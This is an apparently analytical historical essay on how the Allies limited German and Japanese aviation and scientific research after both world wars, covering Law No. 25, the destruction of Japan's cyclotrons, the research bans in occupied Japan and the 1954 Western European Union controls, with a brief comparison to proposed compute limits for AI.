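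This threatened ordinary air traffic, because foreign airliners already exceeded the limits. Britain's de Havilland DH.34 of 1922, for example, carried nine or ten passengers and could reach about 200 km/h. Germany seems to have applied its policy selectively. By 1925, German-made aircraft above the limits were flying within the country under Swedish, Swiss and Italian registration.

The Allies had promised to review the limits every two years to keep up with technical progress. They did not hold the first review, due in May 1924, even though Germany reminded them. They revised the rules in June 1925 but hardly changed them.

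Negotiations made more progress after the Locarno treaties of October 1925. In April 1926 the New Zealand Herald's *New Air Services* (1926) reported a French–German convention that would allow French aircraft to cross Germany and open a route from Paris to Moscow through Berlin. The technical rules took longer to settle. One remaining dispute was whether airlines could employ former air force officers, as Germany wanted, according to the New Zealand Times' *Air Services in Europe* (1926).

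Germany, Britain, France, Belgium, Italy and Japan concluded the Paris Air Agreement in May 1926. The League of Nations treaty series, kept by the United Nations, dates it 22 May, but UK Parliament's *Protocol constituting an Agreement for the application of Article 198* (1926) gives 7 May. The agreement ended the performance limits on civil aircraft but kept the ban on military aviation, including the manufacture of military aircraft. The guarantee committee closed on 9 August, according to the Office of the Historian.

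In July 1926, Germany was still outside the international air convention of 1919. Britain's air secretary told Parliament that month that Germany objected to the convention's rules on admitting non-members' aircraft and to the votes it gave the Allied powers (Hansard, 1926). Britain and Germany later agreed to open their airspace to each other's civil aircraft on equal terms (FCDO, 1928).

### What a performance limit can do

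Measurable limits reduced disputes about speed, because inspectors and manufacturers could fly an aircraft to see whether it exceeded 170 km/h. With such limits, the committee could also judge a design without proving what its owner intended.

Several limits were necessary because different military uses require different traits. Fighters depend most on speed and altitude, whereas bombers of the early 1920s were often slow. The French Farman Goliath, which served as both an airliner and a night bomber, flew at only about 150 km/h. The rules for German aircraft would have classed it as military because of its load, not its speed. But airlines also want to carry heavy loads, so a limit low enough to exclude bombers also excluded large airliners.

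As aircraft improved, the limits put German airliners further behind foreign ones each year, and aircraft just over the limits became less useful in war. By 1925 new fighters could reach about 250 km/h, so an aircraft that flew at 180 km/h was no match for them. Regular reviews could have corrected this, but the countries responsible for them had little reason to hurry because their own manufacturers competed with Germany's. Any fixed threshold in a fast-moving technology has this problem, including the limits on computing power that some people propose for AI.

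Abolishing the limits also had a drawback, because Germany could now legally develop fast or heavy civil aircraft and nobody was responsible for checking their design. The Heinkel He 70, a mail and passenger aircraft of 1932, was faster than most fighters then in service. The Junkers Ju 52 airliner became one of the first bombers of Hitler's air force.

The fuel rule rewarded economical engines, and there is some truth, for gliders, in the claim sometimes made that having less power pushed German designers towards efficiency. But the designs that best support this claim came before the limits. Junkers had built his first all-metal aircraft in 1915, and both the F 13 and the E 4/20 flew before the Allies wrote the rules.

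The evidence that the limits slowed German aviation is stronger. Vocke sees the effect in the aircraft that companies registered after 1922, and Byers finds that the damage lasted longest in engine design, because manufacturers had little reason to develop powerful engines they could not use at home. Byers adds that by 1926 the world market already had too many aircraft and manufacturers, so German companies remained dependent on the state after the limits ended. Inflation and a shortage of capital also hurt them, and nobody can precisely separate those effects from the effects of the limits. But the companies' dependence on the state gave the government, and the army behind it, more influence over the same companies whose military work the Allies had wanted to stop.

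## Licensing research: German science under Control Council Law No. 25

The inspectors of the 1920s checked weapons, factories and aircraft, while German designers kept up their skills, partly by working abroad. After 1945 the victors also limited research. They now governed all of Germany, so no German government could hide a laboratory from them, but it was harder to define what to restrict than it had been for the committee that measured airliners. Inspectors could time an aircraft, but they had no comparable way to measure the military value of an experiment before its result was known.

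### How far to go

British politicians and scientists had started arguing about how to control German science before the war ended, according to *Pushed into Pragmatism* (Hall, 2019), a study of science policy in the British zone. Lady Apsley, a Conservative member of Parliament, wanted to leave the Germans only peaceful subjects such as architecture and send their scientists to work under supervision abroad. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane disagreed, writing in April 1945 that much German research had benefited everyone and that Germans would need science to rejoin the civilised peoples. He also argued that pure research was no threat in itself, because discoveries take so long to reach practical use. He thought it would be enough to ban some applied research, license the rest and inspect laboratories without warning.

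Haldane's argument about delay soon looked weaker. The chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima less than seven years later.

The British government favoured limited controls on German research for a practical reason. British experts thought that trying to watch all of it "would tend to defeat its own object". A cabinet paper of November 1945, signed by the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, recommended controlling a list of dangerous fields and giving German scientists "free play" in the others. Stamm-Kuhlmann quotes the paper in *Deutsche Forschung und internationale Integration 1945-1955*.

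Later that month the British submitted a paper on research control to the four-power committee on Germany's war potential, according to the notes in *German Scientists and Research Institutions in Allied Occupation Policy* (1982). The four powers agreed on a law in April 1946, more easily than the British had expected.

### What the law said

The Allied Control Council's Law No. 25, *Control of Scientific Research* (1946), aimed to prohibit research for military purposes, to control it in other fields where it might create a "war potential", and to direct it "along peaceful lines". The American, British, French and Soviet commanders signed it on 29 April.

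The law treated fundamental and applied research differently. It defined fundamental research as exploratory work to discover new knowledge, laws of nature, compounds or materials. Applied research meant putting knowledge to industrial use, taking a result to the pilot-plant stage, improving a manufacturing process, or testing new devices.

Two schedules listed sensitive fields. Schedule A began with nuclear physics, aerodynamics, aircraft engines, rockets, jet propulsion and shipbuilding. It also covered radar, remote control, electronic coding and the chemicals used in explosives and propellants. Schedule B listed fields with large civil markets, including broadcasting, radio valves, ball bearings, synthetic oil and synthetic rubber.

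| Subject of the work | Applied research | Fundamental research |
|---|---|---|
| Wholly or primarily military | Banned | Banned |
| Schedule A | Banned | Allowed after written notification |
| Schedule B | Allowed with the zone commander's written permission | Allowed |
| Anything else | Allowed after written notification | Allowed |

Only establishments authorised by the zone commander could do the research marked "allowed" in the table. The law also banned fundamental research that needed installations whose size or special construction would make them valuable for applied military research. A physicist could therefore study the theory of the atomic nucleus, but building a nuclear reactor to test it would almost certainly have been illegal.

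Each establishment had to register its research and technical staff and send in a technical report every four months. The report had to give the title, scope, funding and possible applications of each project, with enough data for a competent reader to check the results. The establishment also had to write an annual report in the least technical language possible, and supply its accounts and an equipment list on demand. The zone commander could inspect the establishment.

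The head of an establishment and the heads of its units were responsible for compliance. A military court could send an offender to prison for up to five years or to hard labour for up to fifteen. In serious cases it could impose the death penalty or hard labour for life. It could also dissolve the establishment and confiscate its property.

Historians disagree about how restrictive the law was. Stamm-Kuhlmann sees a British policy of general tolerance with control in specific areas, while Hall writes that the law seriously limited German science and threatened economic recovery. Both descriptions have some basis in the text. The law banned few subjects of fundamental research outright, but it put every laboratory in Germany under a licensing system and barred several industries from their main fields of development.

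### Where fundamental research ended

Under the definitions, officers had to judge a project's purpose and how far it had advanced. They could compare its stated aim with its source of funding, equipment and possible applications, all of which the scientists had to report. Equipment was the easiest of these to check, because an inspector could see a wind tunnel without guessing at anyone's intentions.

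The search for new compounds was harder to classify. The law counted it as fundamental research, but the German chemist Gerhard Schrader had discovered the nerve agent tabun in 1936 while looking for insecticides. An officer who read a description of his project beforehand would have had little reason to stop it.

For some chemicals, the Allies could limit research by concentration. Concentrated hydrogen peroxide can propel rockets, while weaker solutions have many civil uses, so Law No. 25 banned applied research on it above 50 per cent. The Allied Control Council's *Änderung des Gesetzes Nr. 25* (1946), an amendment of that November, lowered the limit to 37 per cent, and a later law set it at 40. As with the aircraft rules of 1922, a numerical limit made checking easier, but the Allies still had to decide where to set it.

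The terms "fundamental," "basic" and "applied" research had no fixed meaning. The historian Carola Sachse, in *Basic Research in the Max Planck Society*, shows that British officials had adopted "fundamental research" during the First World War for work that was both scientifically important and useful to industry. By the 1940s military planners were using "basic" for long-range strategic research and "applied" for immediate tactical research, so a basic project could be entirely military. Hall cites the historian David Cassidy's finding that the distinction between pure and applied work ceased to matter to many officials discussing German science.

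One British official, whom Stamm-Kuhlmann quotes, thought that control by subject was misguided from the start. The official warned that military scientists would use "peaceful" inventions to "keep their hands in" until the occupiers left, and therefore wanted to bar everyone who had done military research from all scientific work. The law instead removed senior scientists who had been active Nazis, but stated that past work on weapons was not in itself a reason for dismissal.

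The official was right about how skills survive, as German officers and submarine designers had shown in the 1920s. But a ban on people would have put thousands of trained scientists out of work while the Soviet Union and the Western powers were competing to hire them.

### The paperwork of a one-man laboratory

The CIA's *Research Establishments* (1951) lists files that German laboratories in the American zone and the American sector of Berlin submitted between 1946 and 1948. One entry is for Johannes Schunack, an engineer in Berlin-Friedenau who worked on television apparatus.

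Schunack first needed authorisation as a research establishment. The American forms required a register of staff, a personal questionnaire for each person and full details of premises and equipment. A copy of the questionnaire, Form E, survives in Munich with a German translation of the American regulations, catalogued under the Deutsches Museum's *Vorschriften der Bayerischen Militärverwaltung für die wissenschaftliche Forschung* (1946).

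Schunack also had to apply for written permission for the project itself, because improving television equipment was applied research and television services were on Schedule B. Once he started work, he had to send the Americans a report every four months. His entry, coded BS-144, lists him as the only researcher and describes his work in two words.

Justus Petri, a physicist elsewhere in Berlin, listed theoretical atomic physics and meteorology. Atomic physics was a Schedule A subject, but his work was theoretical, so it probably counted as fundamental and required no suspicious equipment. He therefore had to notify the Americans before starting but did not need permission for the project.

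Few of the neighbouring entries have any obvious connection with war. There are entries for thirty private laboratories in the American sector of Berlin alone, including those of a woman who made fingernail preparations, a chemist who extracted oil from cherry stones and a botanist who studied papyrus as a source of cellulose. University institutes reported on animal breeding and the grafting of fruit trees. The Allied inspectors of the 1920s had been too few for the factories they had to visit. Law No. 25 created a similar problem, because somebody had to read the reports from all these laboratories to find the few that mattered.

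The reports also had value as intelligence. In November 1951 the CIA told other American agencies that it could lend them the complete set. Law No. 25 required scientists to give the occupiers detailed results but did not limit the use of those results to arms control. A scientist who complied fully might therefore be handing unpublished work to foreign competitors.

### Four zones, four policies

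The law left authorisation and inspection to each zone commander, so its effect depended heavily on where a scientist lived. Cassidy notes in *Technological reparations in the aftermath of World War II* (2019) that each occupying power tended to pursue its own policies. Julius Edelstein, who had advised the US secretary of state on reparations, wrote in *Science as Reparations* (1948) that the Allies never agreed on how much scientific organisation to leave in Germany.

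British officials were the quickest to support research. On 3 January 1946, almost four months before the law, Otto Hahn returned from internment in England and received an order to restart German science in the British zone. Balcar (2019), in *Die Ursprünge der Max-Planck-Gesellschaft*, reports that the order mentioned in particular the institutes of the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, Germany's main research organisation outside the universities.

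The order came from the Research Branch of the British control commission, which had to watch for dangerous work and discourage scientists from leaving, especially to work for the Soviets. A separate intelligence branch gathered information on research in the zone, and a committee of senior British scientists advised the government. Bertie Blount, who later led the Research Branch, was a chemist with a doctorate from Frankfurt. An officer like Blount could follow a technical report, but he also sympathized with the people he was checking as fellow scientists.

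As the law came into force, the Research Branch began to argue that control should create good conditions for German research to develop, as well as prevent "undesirable things". One British scheme was to give German firms government and industrial research contracts, partly to keep their scientists out of "subversive channels".

In the American zone, General Lucius Clay interpreted the law strictly. The American authorities wanted to dissolve the Kaiser Wilhelm Society because it had done military research and, in their view, served the Nazi state. Clay assured Hahn in April 1947 that the search for scientific truth was "the undeniable right of all peoples". According to Stamm-Kuhlmann, Clay did not object to research in the individual institutes but thought the society's central administration held too much power.

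The Soviet commander had signed the same law, but Edelstein heard from sources he considered reliable that scientists in the Soviet zone were getting generous money, equipment and privileges regardless of their political past. Soviet-run institutes around Bleicherode employed Germans to reconstruct the V-2 rocket until October 1946, although Schedule A banned applied research on rocket propulsion. No outside body inspected the occupiers, so they could break their own rules.

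The French also hired German specialists, though British officials worried less about the French than about the Soviets. The Max Planck Society, successor to the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, covered the British zone from 1946, the American zone from February 1948, and the French zone only later.

In July 1946 the British research board in Germany pointed out that Law No. 25 did not cover scientists who were out of work or outside research establishments, and that these people would find a "ready market" with the Russians. Closing a laboratory could move its expertise to a country the British feared more than Germany. By December, the Research Branch thought encouraging peaceful research was the most effective way to keep scientists in the West.

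### The later controls and their end

In January 1949 the three Western powers set up a joint Military Security Board to watch for German rearmament. One of its divisions dealt with scientific research. When West Germany gained its own government that September, the Allies kept their authority over disarmament. The Occupation Statute, published in the Federal Register (1949), extended this authority to "related fields of scientific research" and let the Allies demand and verify information.

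A new research law took effect in the Western zones on 12 September. The American version is in the Bayerisches Gesetz- und Verordnungsblatt's *Überwachung der wissenschaftlichen Forschung* (1949). Institutes no longer needed authorisation for most work but had to notify the authorities before starting. They had to report every six months on fields in the two schedules and once a year on others. Applied research on Schedule B subjects still required a permit, and applied research on Schedule A subjects remained prohibited.

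The Allies also revised the schedules. They moved shipbuilding from the banned list to the permit list, took ball bearings off both, and exempted steam turbines, heat exchangers and other ordinary machinery. They added methods for mass-producing disease-carrying microbes and insects to the banned list. They dropped the research law's special rule against large installations, but a separate Allied law of March 1950 controlled nuclear materials and equipment.

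German officials now made the first checks. The premier of each state had to prevent forbidden research, collect the applications and reports, and investigate where necessary. Bavaria gave the job to its economics ministry, which had an obvious interest in helping local companies. The Allies kept the right to inspect for themselves.

The new law also made all filings secret and allowed authorities to use them only for supervision, which gave German scientists some of the protection they had lacked in 1946. The maximum penalty fell to life imprisonment, with fines of up to 500,000 marks.

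The Military Security Board stopped work in May 1955, when West Germany became sovereign and joined NATO. Chancellor Adenauer had promised the West a German army and renounced the manufacture of certain weapons, but this did not bring back research licensing. Stamm-Kuhlmann notes that former weapons researchers then returned to many of their old projects, as the British official had predicted.

### Did the controls hold German science back?

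German research was in poor condition before the law existed. *U.S., British battle Russians in sinister ‘game’ for scientists*, a February 1946 news report, described it as virtually at a standstill except for Allied-sponsored projects, and expected shortages of equipment, materials and books to limit the universities for years. Physics Today's *German science* attributes the decline to wartime isolation, bombing, and the deaths and emigration of outstanding scientists under the Nazis. Balcar's history of the Max Planck Society adds a lack of money and space. About three-quarters of the scientific staff in the institutes evacuated from Berlin had left the city by the end of the war.

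In the first years, shortages and the loss of people probably did more damage to most fields than Law No. 25 did, since a chemist who had no glassware could do little with a licence. The law's effects are harder to separate from those of emigration after 1945, because some scientists left when the occupiers would not let them work in their own field.

Money and supplies improved after the currency reform of 1948 and the start of Marshall Plan aid, but the bans on nuclear and aeronautical development continued. The case that controls delayed German research is therefore much stronger in those two fields. Norway and the Netherlands started a joint research reactor in 1951, whereas West Germany's first, bought from the United States, began operating at Garching in October 1957. Norway had heavy water and the Netherlands had uranium, so West Germany might not have matched them even without controls.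 But it had experienced nuclear scientists, including Hahn and the physicist Werner Heisenberg, and the controls prohibited it from building a reactor.

The ban on aeronautical research covered the decade in which jet engines replaced piston engines in most fighters. The Allies had also dismantled research facilities and recruited many of the leading engineers, so the ban accounts for only part of Germany's lost time in the field.

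The claim that the controls helped to preserve basic science rests mainly on the case of the Max Planck Society. In February 1947 Hahn and the Kaiser Wilhelm Society's secretary-general, Ernst Telschow, sent Clay a paper arguing that their organisation had concentrated on basic research even during the war. Sachse thinks the Americans were right to accuse the society of military research, and shows that much of its work had always mixed scientific and practical aims. But the argument suited the society and the occupiers alike, because it allowed British officials to support the institutes and Americans to encourage European science while keeping applications with military potential in the United States.

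Nearly all of the Kaiser Wilhelm Society's roughly 40 institutes survived within the Max Planck Society. They owed this at least as much to British officers, foreign scientists and the Rockefeller Foundation as to the wording of Law No. 25, although the law had made fundamental research the safest kind for an institute to say it was doing. The category remained in use after the controls ended. In the 1950s and 1960s, the Max Planck Society was still debating whether particular fields counted as basic research and so belonged in its institutes.

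## Banning research: nuclear physics and aeronautics in occupied Japan

In Germany the Allies licensed most research, but in Japan they banned two whole fields, atomic energy and aeronautics. A ban should be easier to enforce than a licence, because an inspector only has to decide whether a project belongs to the field, not what it is for. But the Americans running the occupation had trouble deciding where each field ended, and an early mistake led to the destruction of all Japan's cyclotrons. The 1951 peace treaty provided for no inspectors to replace the bans, yet Japan has never built nuclear weapons.

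### The orders of autumn 1945

General Douglas MacArthur governed Japan as Supreme Commander for the Allied Powers (SCAP), a name also used for his headquarters. In Directive No. 3 of 22 September, SCAP (1945) told the Japanese government to prohibit research aimed at the "mass separation" of uranium-235 or other radioactive elements. Uranium-235 makes up less than 1 per cent of natural uranium, and concentrating it is the hardest part of making a uranium bomb. Every laboratory had to list its projects since 1940, admit Allied inspectors at any time and submit five copies of a monthly report typed in English.

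The directive did not restrict most of nuclear physics. But the American occupation policy behind it ruled out all activities relating to atomic energy, according to Low (2006) in *Accelerators and politics in postwar Japan*.

Directive No. 3 also banned the production of all aircraft, including civil ones. On 18 November SCAP (1945) extended the ban to almost everything connected with flying. The Japanese government had until the end of the year to dissolve every airline and aviation training company and hand over a register of their engineers, researchers and pilots. No Japanese citizen could own an aircraft, an engine or a working model, and nobody could teach aerodynamics. Washington had decided that Japan should have neither civil nor military aircraft, so SCAP did not have to distinguish between them, which the Allies had struggled to do in Germany.

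The ban on teaching went further than it needed to, since engineers also use aerodynamics to design fans, turbines and bridges. In June 1946 SCAP narrowed it to research and organised instruction for forbidden activities, so inspectors had to judge what the work was for after all (SCAP 1946). The same order stopped Japanese companies from having aircraft designed or built abroad, as German companies had done in the 1920s. Low notes that Japanese people could hardly travel overseas before 1949 anyway, and could not send mail abroad until May 1948.

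### The destruction of the cyclotrons

A cyclotron accelerates charged particles with an alternating voltage while a magnet bends their path into a widening spiral. Physicists use the particles to study atomic nuclei and to make radioactive tracers for medicine and biology. In 1945 Japan had two cyclotrons at RIKEN, a research institute in Tokyo, one at Osaka University and an unfinished one at Kyoto University.

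The Americans had some reason to be suspicious. Yoshio Nishina, who ran the RIKEN machines, had led a wartime project to separate uranium for a bomb, until an air raid destroyed the apparatus in April 1945, according to the Nuclear Museum. Bunsaku Arakatsu's group in Kyoto had designed a centrifuge for the same purpose but never built it. A cyclotron's magnet can also be adapted to separate isotopes. But the American plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had needed more than a thousand separators of this kind, so four cyclotrons could have helped with bomb research but not supplied enough uranium for a bomb.

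In October 1945 Nishina asked to use a cyclotron for biology, medicine, chemistry and metallurgy. SCAP agreed, then referred the matter to Washington and withdrew its permission. Low concludes that this request prompted the destruction of Japan's cyclotrons. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the American atomic bomb project, asked a member of his staff to "secure" them, and somebody apparently took this to mean "destroy". The order then went through the office of the secretary of war, Robert Patterson, to MacArthur.

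On 20 November an American naval officer, Thomas Smith, visited Kyoto with two colleagues. Arakatsu proudly showed them the cyclotron, and Smith told him they had orders to destroy it. Arakatsu protested that it had no military use. On the morning of 24 November, American troops began dismantling the cyclotrons in Kyoto, Osaka and Tokyo at the same time. Nishina pleaded with the soldiers, saying that his larger cyclotron represented ten years of his life and had nothing to do with bombs. The soldiers dumped both RIKEN machines in Tokyo Bay.

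The first news reports followed the official reasoning. The Press Association's *Wanton Act of Barbarism Alleged* described marines with dynamite, sledgehammers and crowbars destroying equipment "capable of" making atomic bombs. Time reported that scientists at Oak Ridge called the destruction "wanton and stupid" and compared it to the German burning of the Louvain library. According to the Nelson Evening Mail's *Destruction of Cyclotrons* (1945), MacArthur's headquarters said on 28 November that occupation officers had merely carried out an order from a higher authority. The physicist Karl Compton and other American scientists also protested, and Patterson admitted that the War Department had made a mistake.

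Even if the order began with a misread word, that doesn't explain why nobody stopped it. SCAP had approved peaceful uses of the cyclotrons only weeks before, and its soldiers were already guarding Japanese laboratories. The soldiers could have sealed the machines until a physicist examined them.

According to Low, this was the only research programme that the occupation closed because it objected to the work. Other scientists avoided any subject that might break the rules, so the ban probably stopped more research than the occupation's records show.

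### Physicists as supervisors

The affair showed SCAP that it needed staff who understood the equipment they were inspecting. It recruited two American physicists, Harry Kelly and Gerald Fox, who arrived in January 1946. Both had worked on radar during the war, not the atomic bomb, so they could not accidentally reveal nuclear secrets. Fox left after eight months, but Kelly stayed for four years. Like the British research officers in Germany, he became a sponsor of the scientists he supervised. He helped Nishina save RIKEN when the occupation broke up the large industrial groups, and he helped found the Science Council of Japan, which represented scientists to the government.

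SCAP soon eased its reporting rules. In a note of March 1946, staff acknowledged that there had been "no clear cut policy concerning research" and that monthly reports were of little value. In May SCAP (1946) replaced them with half-yearly reports, in which laboratories also had to list their plans for the next six months. It permitted research and teaching in everything except "warlike activities".

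Under the supervision plan described in the staff note, SCAP's departments divided the laboratories by subject, with health officers taking medical institutes and communications officers taking communications laboratories. Each department then decided whether to approve a project, based on a report, a visit or both. This spared laboratories repeated visits and ensured that people who knew the subject read their reports. From September 1946, under a new form issued by SCAP (1946), a laboratory could begin work as soon as it submitted its report. Most Japanese scientists now faced lighter controls than scientists in Germany, where establishments still needed authorisation.

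### The Far Eastern Commission's ban

In December 1946 the American government proposed research rules for Japan that closely followed the Allied research law in Germany. The State-War-Navy Coordinating Committee's *Appendix “B” of SWNCC 52/23 as Approved December 6* (1946) would have allowed fundamental nuclear research on much the same terms, and even the separation of isotopes in minute quantities.

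The proposal went to the Far Eastern Commission, the eleven-country body that set occupation policy. Australia, China, New Zealand, the Philippines and the Soviet Union opposed it, and a small committee wrote a stricter text. The new wording, given in the Australian *Embassy in Washington to Department of External Affairs* (1947), prohibited all atomic energy research "of either a fundamental or applied nature". The commission adopted it unanimously on 30 January 1947. Japan could still process radioactive materials for purposes such as medical radium, but only with SCAP's approval in each case.

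The ban did not stop theoretical physics, which needed no machines. Sin-itiro Tomonaga held a weekly seminar in bombed-out buildings and later shared a Nobel Prize for theoretical work he had begun during the war. Hideki Yukawa won the prize in 1949. But experimenters had only a few smaller accelerators left.

SCAP began to relax the ban before the occupation ended. In 1951 Ernest Lawrence, the American inventor of the cyclotron, visited Japan and asked SCAP to let Japanese physicists build a new one. SCAP's economic and scientific staff hesitated, largely because of the cost, according to Low. Lawrence persuaded them that the project was affordable by pointing out that RIKEN still had a spare prewar magnet. RIKEN's successor completed a small cyclotron in 1952.

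### A peace treaty without inspectors

In 1946 the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, proposed a treaty under which the United States, Britain, China and the Soviet Union would keep Japan disarmed and under inspection for 25 years. *Addison to Australian Government* (Addison, 1946), a cable from the British dominions secretary, gives the draft. The draft banned all aircraft and the military use of laboratories. It allowed a four-power commission to inspect "any and all parts of Japanese territory" and report violations by majority vote. The four governments would then agree on a response, including force if necessary. Japan would have to accept these terms before the occupation could end.

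*American Policy Toward Japan's Military Capability During the Occupation* (Kinugawa, 1985) shows from American diplomatic papers that Byrnes was more interested in a matching treaty for Germany. He hoped it would calm Soviet fears and persuade Moscow to loosen its hold on Eastern Europe. When the Soviet Union rejected the German treaty, the Americans dropped the Japanese one without serious negotiations.

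American planners still put similar controls, including limits on research, into their early drafts of a peace treaty. But by the late 1940s they feared the Soviet Union more than Japan. Kinugawa finds two sharp changes in American policy, in early 1948 and in mid-1950, when the Korean War began. Within weeks of the war's start, MacArthur ordered Japan to create a National Police Reserve of 75,000 men.

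Other former enemies still feared Japan. New Zealand officials wanted the treaty to ban an aircraft industry and aeronautical research, because civil factories could easily switch to making warplanes and a pool of skilled engineers was itself a military asset. But they warned that detailed inspection over many years could set the supervising powers against one another. The United States eventually signed security pacts with Australia, New Zealand and the Philippines in return for their acceptance of a treaty without arms limits. The American promise to defend them gave these countries some of the reassurance they had wanted from inspection.

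John Foster Dulles, who negotiated the treaty for the United States, had also changed his mind. In October 1945 he had said that former enemies' arms should be limited and supervised to prevent secret rearmament like Germany's after the First World War. At the peace conference in September 1951, he warned that a vengeful treaty often comes back on its authors like a "boomerang" (Dulles 1951, *John Foster Dulles's Speech at the San Francisco Peace Conference*). He also argued that a country that could not defend itself was not really sovereign, and that an alliance would let Japan be secure without forces large enough to threaten others.

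Takako Ueta's chapter on Japan in Tanner's United Nations study calls the outcome a "non-control regime" and traces the peace treaty's development from a "hard peace" to a "soft peace". The arms clauses were soft, but Japan was not in the position of an ordinary sovereign state, because on the day it signed the peace treaty it also signed a security treaty that kept American forces in the country. About 200,000 American troops were still there after the occupation ended in April 1952.

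### What took the place of controls

Article 9 of the constitution, in force since May 1947, renounces war and states that Japan will never maintain "land, sea, and air forces, as well as other war potential". MacArthur had told his staff to include the renunciation. Kinugawa argues that MacArthur wanted Japan to show the Allies it had given up militarism, so that they would let it keep its emperor.

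American leaders soon regretted Article 9. Vice-President Richard Nixon said in Tokyo in 1953 that the United States had made a mistake in 1946, and urged Japan to rearm. Japan turned its police reserve into the Self-Defence Forces in 1954, arguing that the article allows the minimum needed for self-defence, but did not amend it. By then the United States wanted more Japanese soldiers than Japan was willing to provide.

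Japan also made its own nuclear rules. When politicians proposed the first budget for reactors in March 1954, the Science Council demanded that all atomic research be open, democratic and independent. The Atomic Energy Basic Law of 1955 includes these principles and limits nuclear work to peaceful purposes. In 1967 Prime Minister Eisaku Sato promised that Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, make them or allow them into the country. The last of these promises was less reliable, since the United States kept nuclear weapons or components at several places in Japan, as Low notes. In 1976 Japan ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and so accepted IAEA inspection of all its nuclear material.

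Public opinion pushed in the same direction. Yoshida (2024) writes that fear of nuclear weapons grew faster in Japan than anywhere else, although there was no visible movement against them during the occupation. Censorship may partly explain why there was none. SCAP restricted Japanese studies of atomic bomb damage and their publication, and a full collection of the reports did not appear until 1953, according to Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Documenting Hiroshima of 1945*.

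In March 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated 23 men on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. That July, residents of Tanashi, near Tokyo, learned that physicists planned to build an accelerator laboratory there. The town council voted 11 to 10 against it, partly because councillors did not trust the government to keep the research peaceful. Tomonaga spent a long evening answering questions from more than a hundred residents. The laboratory opened anyway in 1955, but the physicists agreed to a liaison committee with the town.

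### Aircraft engineers in the railways

The aviation ban lasted throughout the occupation, according to The Japan Times' *up up and away* (2007). Drawing on a history by Takashi Nishiyama, Physics Today's *From planes to trains* (2015) reports that physicists could often find posts in the United States, but aircraft engineers mostly stayed in Japan for cultural, financial and other reasons. Some joined the car industry, and several of the best went to the national railways' research institute.

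The railway institute's staff grew from 385 to 1,162 in 1945. Koyama (2002), in *From the old military technology in Japan to the railway technology*, counts 82 recruits that year from the army, the navy and the main aviation research institute, but says in one place that they joined the railway institute and in another that they joined the railways as a whole. Even if all 82 joined the railway institute, they made up only about a tenth of its growth.

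A few former military engineers mattered a great deal to the Shinkansen, the high-speed line between Tokyo and Osaka that opened in 1964. Tadashi Matsudaira had studied vibration in the Zero fighter for the navy. At high speed, a train's wheels can sway from side to side until they derail, and Matsudaira showed that this swaying reinforces itself, much as some vibrations in aircraft do. Tadanao Miki, another naval engineer, proposed studying the airflow around fast trains, and wind-tunnel tests began in 1953. Former army engineers led the work on signalling and overhead wires.

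Koyama gives them only part of the credit. Railway planners had set the basic specifications for a bullet train in 1938, and a career railwayman led the research on track. The newcomers brought theoretical methods to a field that had relied mainly on trial and experiment.

Japan flew its first jet aircraft in August 1945, days before the surrender, and then missed nearly seven years in which other countries replaced their piston-engined fighters with jets. By 1956 Mitsubishi was assembling American F-86 jet fighters under licence. The first Japanese airliner designed after the war, the YS-11, flew in 1962 with British engines. Bombing and lack of money would have held the industry back anyway. But the complete ban on aircraft design and manufacture probably did more damage to aeronautics than the ban on nuclear research did to nuclear physics, where theorists could carry on.

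Japanese nuclear experimenters had to wait until 1957 for a cyclotron as large as the one Nishina had lost. Japan's first reactor, bought from the United States, began operating in August of that year, two months before West Germany's. For part of the occupation, the Allies had banned even fundamental research on atomic energy in Japan while allowing some in Germany, but the stricter rule did not obviously delay Japan's first reactor. Both countries depended on the United States for reactors and fuel, which it was willing to sell only from the mid-1950s.

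### Bans or choice

The occupation banned aviation at least as thoroughly as atomic energy. Japan was nevertheless assembling jet fighters four years after regaining sovereignty, while it has never made a nuclear weapon. The research bans therefore cannot by themselves explain Japan's nuclear restraint. A lack of ability cannot explain it either, at least since the 1970s, when Japan had a large nuclear industry and could separate plutonium.

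Domestic choice explains more, but American policy also influenced Japan. The United States wanted Japanese fighters to help with air defence but did not want a Japanese bomb, and it offered the protection of its own nuclear weapons. In the late 1960s Sato's government had scholars secretly study whether Japan should build nuclear weapons. They concluded that it was technically possible but would leave Japan diplomatically isolated and no safer. Both American pressure and Japanese public opinion were against nuclear weapons, so it is hard to say how far either alone would have restrained Japan. The United States also pressed Japan to build up its conventional forces, but the Japanese public resisted, and Japan rearmed more slowly than Washington wanted.

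## From imposed to accepted limits: West Germany and the Western European Union

Japan regained its sovereignty without arms limits or inspectors. West Germany accepted both in 1954 as part of the agreements that ended the occupation, and it then caused the inspectors less trouble than France or Britain did. Some of the checks applied to every Western European Union member on the mainland, but the bans on making particular weapons applied only to West Germany.

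### The bargain of 1954

In 1950 France's allies began calling for a West German army, which the French government did not want. That October it proposed that German units serve in a common European army instead. In May 1952 six countries signed a treaty to form this army under a European Defence Community. The treaty restricted arms production without naming Germany. Members would have needed unanimous permission to make atomic and certain other weapons in "strategically exposed areas", which in practice meant West Germany. But France would also have had to put much of its own army under common control, and on 30 August 1954 the French National Assembly voted to drop the treaty.

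Britain's foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, then suggested adapting the Brussels Treaty, which Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had signed in 1948. The treaty's preamble provided for steps against any new German "policy of aggression". In October 1954 the members replaced this passage with one about European unity and invited West Germany and Italy to join. The enlarged pact became the Western European Union (WEU). The texts are in the UK Foreign Office's *Protocols to the Treaty signed at Brussels on March 17, 1948* (1955).

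West Germany gained a great deal. The occupation ended, and the country joined NATO and took a seat on the WEU's Council. It could raise an army of 12 divisions, an air force of about 1,350 aircraft and a small navy. Britain promised to keep four divisions and a tactical air force on the European mainland, and not to withdraw them against the wishes of most WEU members except in an overseas emergency.

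The timing also favoured West Germany. Under the first protocol, the arms controls could not take effect until the country had formally joined NATO. It became sovereign on 5 May 1955, and the controls began the next day. In 1919, by contrast, Germany had to disarm before the Allies would consider admitting it to the League of Nations. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, says West German sovereignty was conditional on membership of Western security institutions, and calls the experience an "education in multilateralism".

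### "In its territory"

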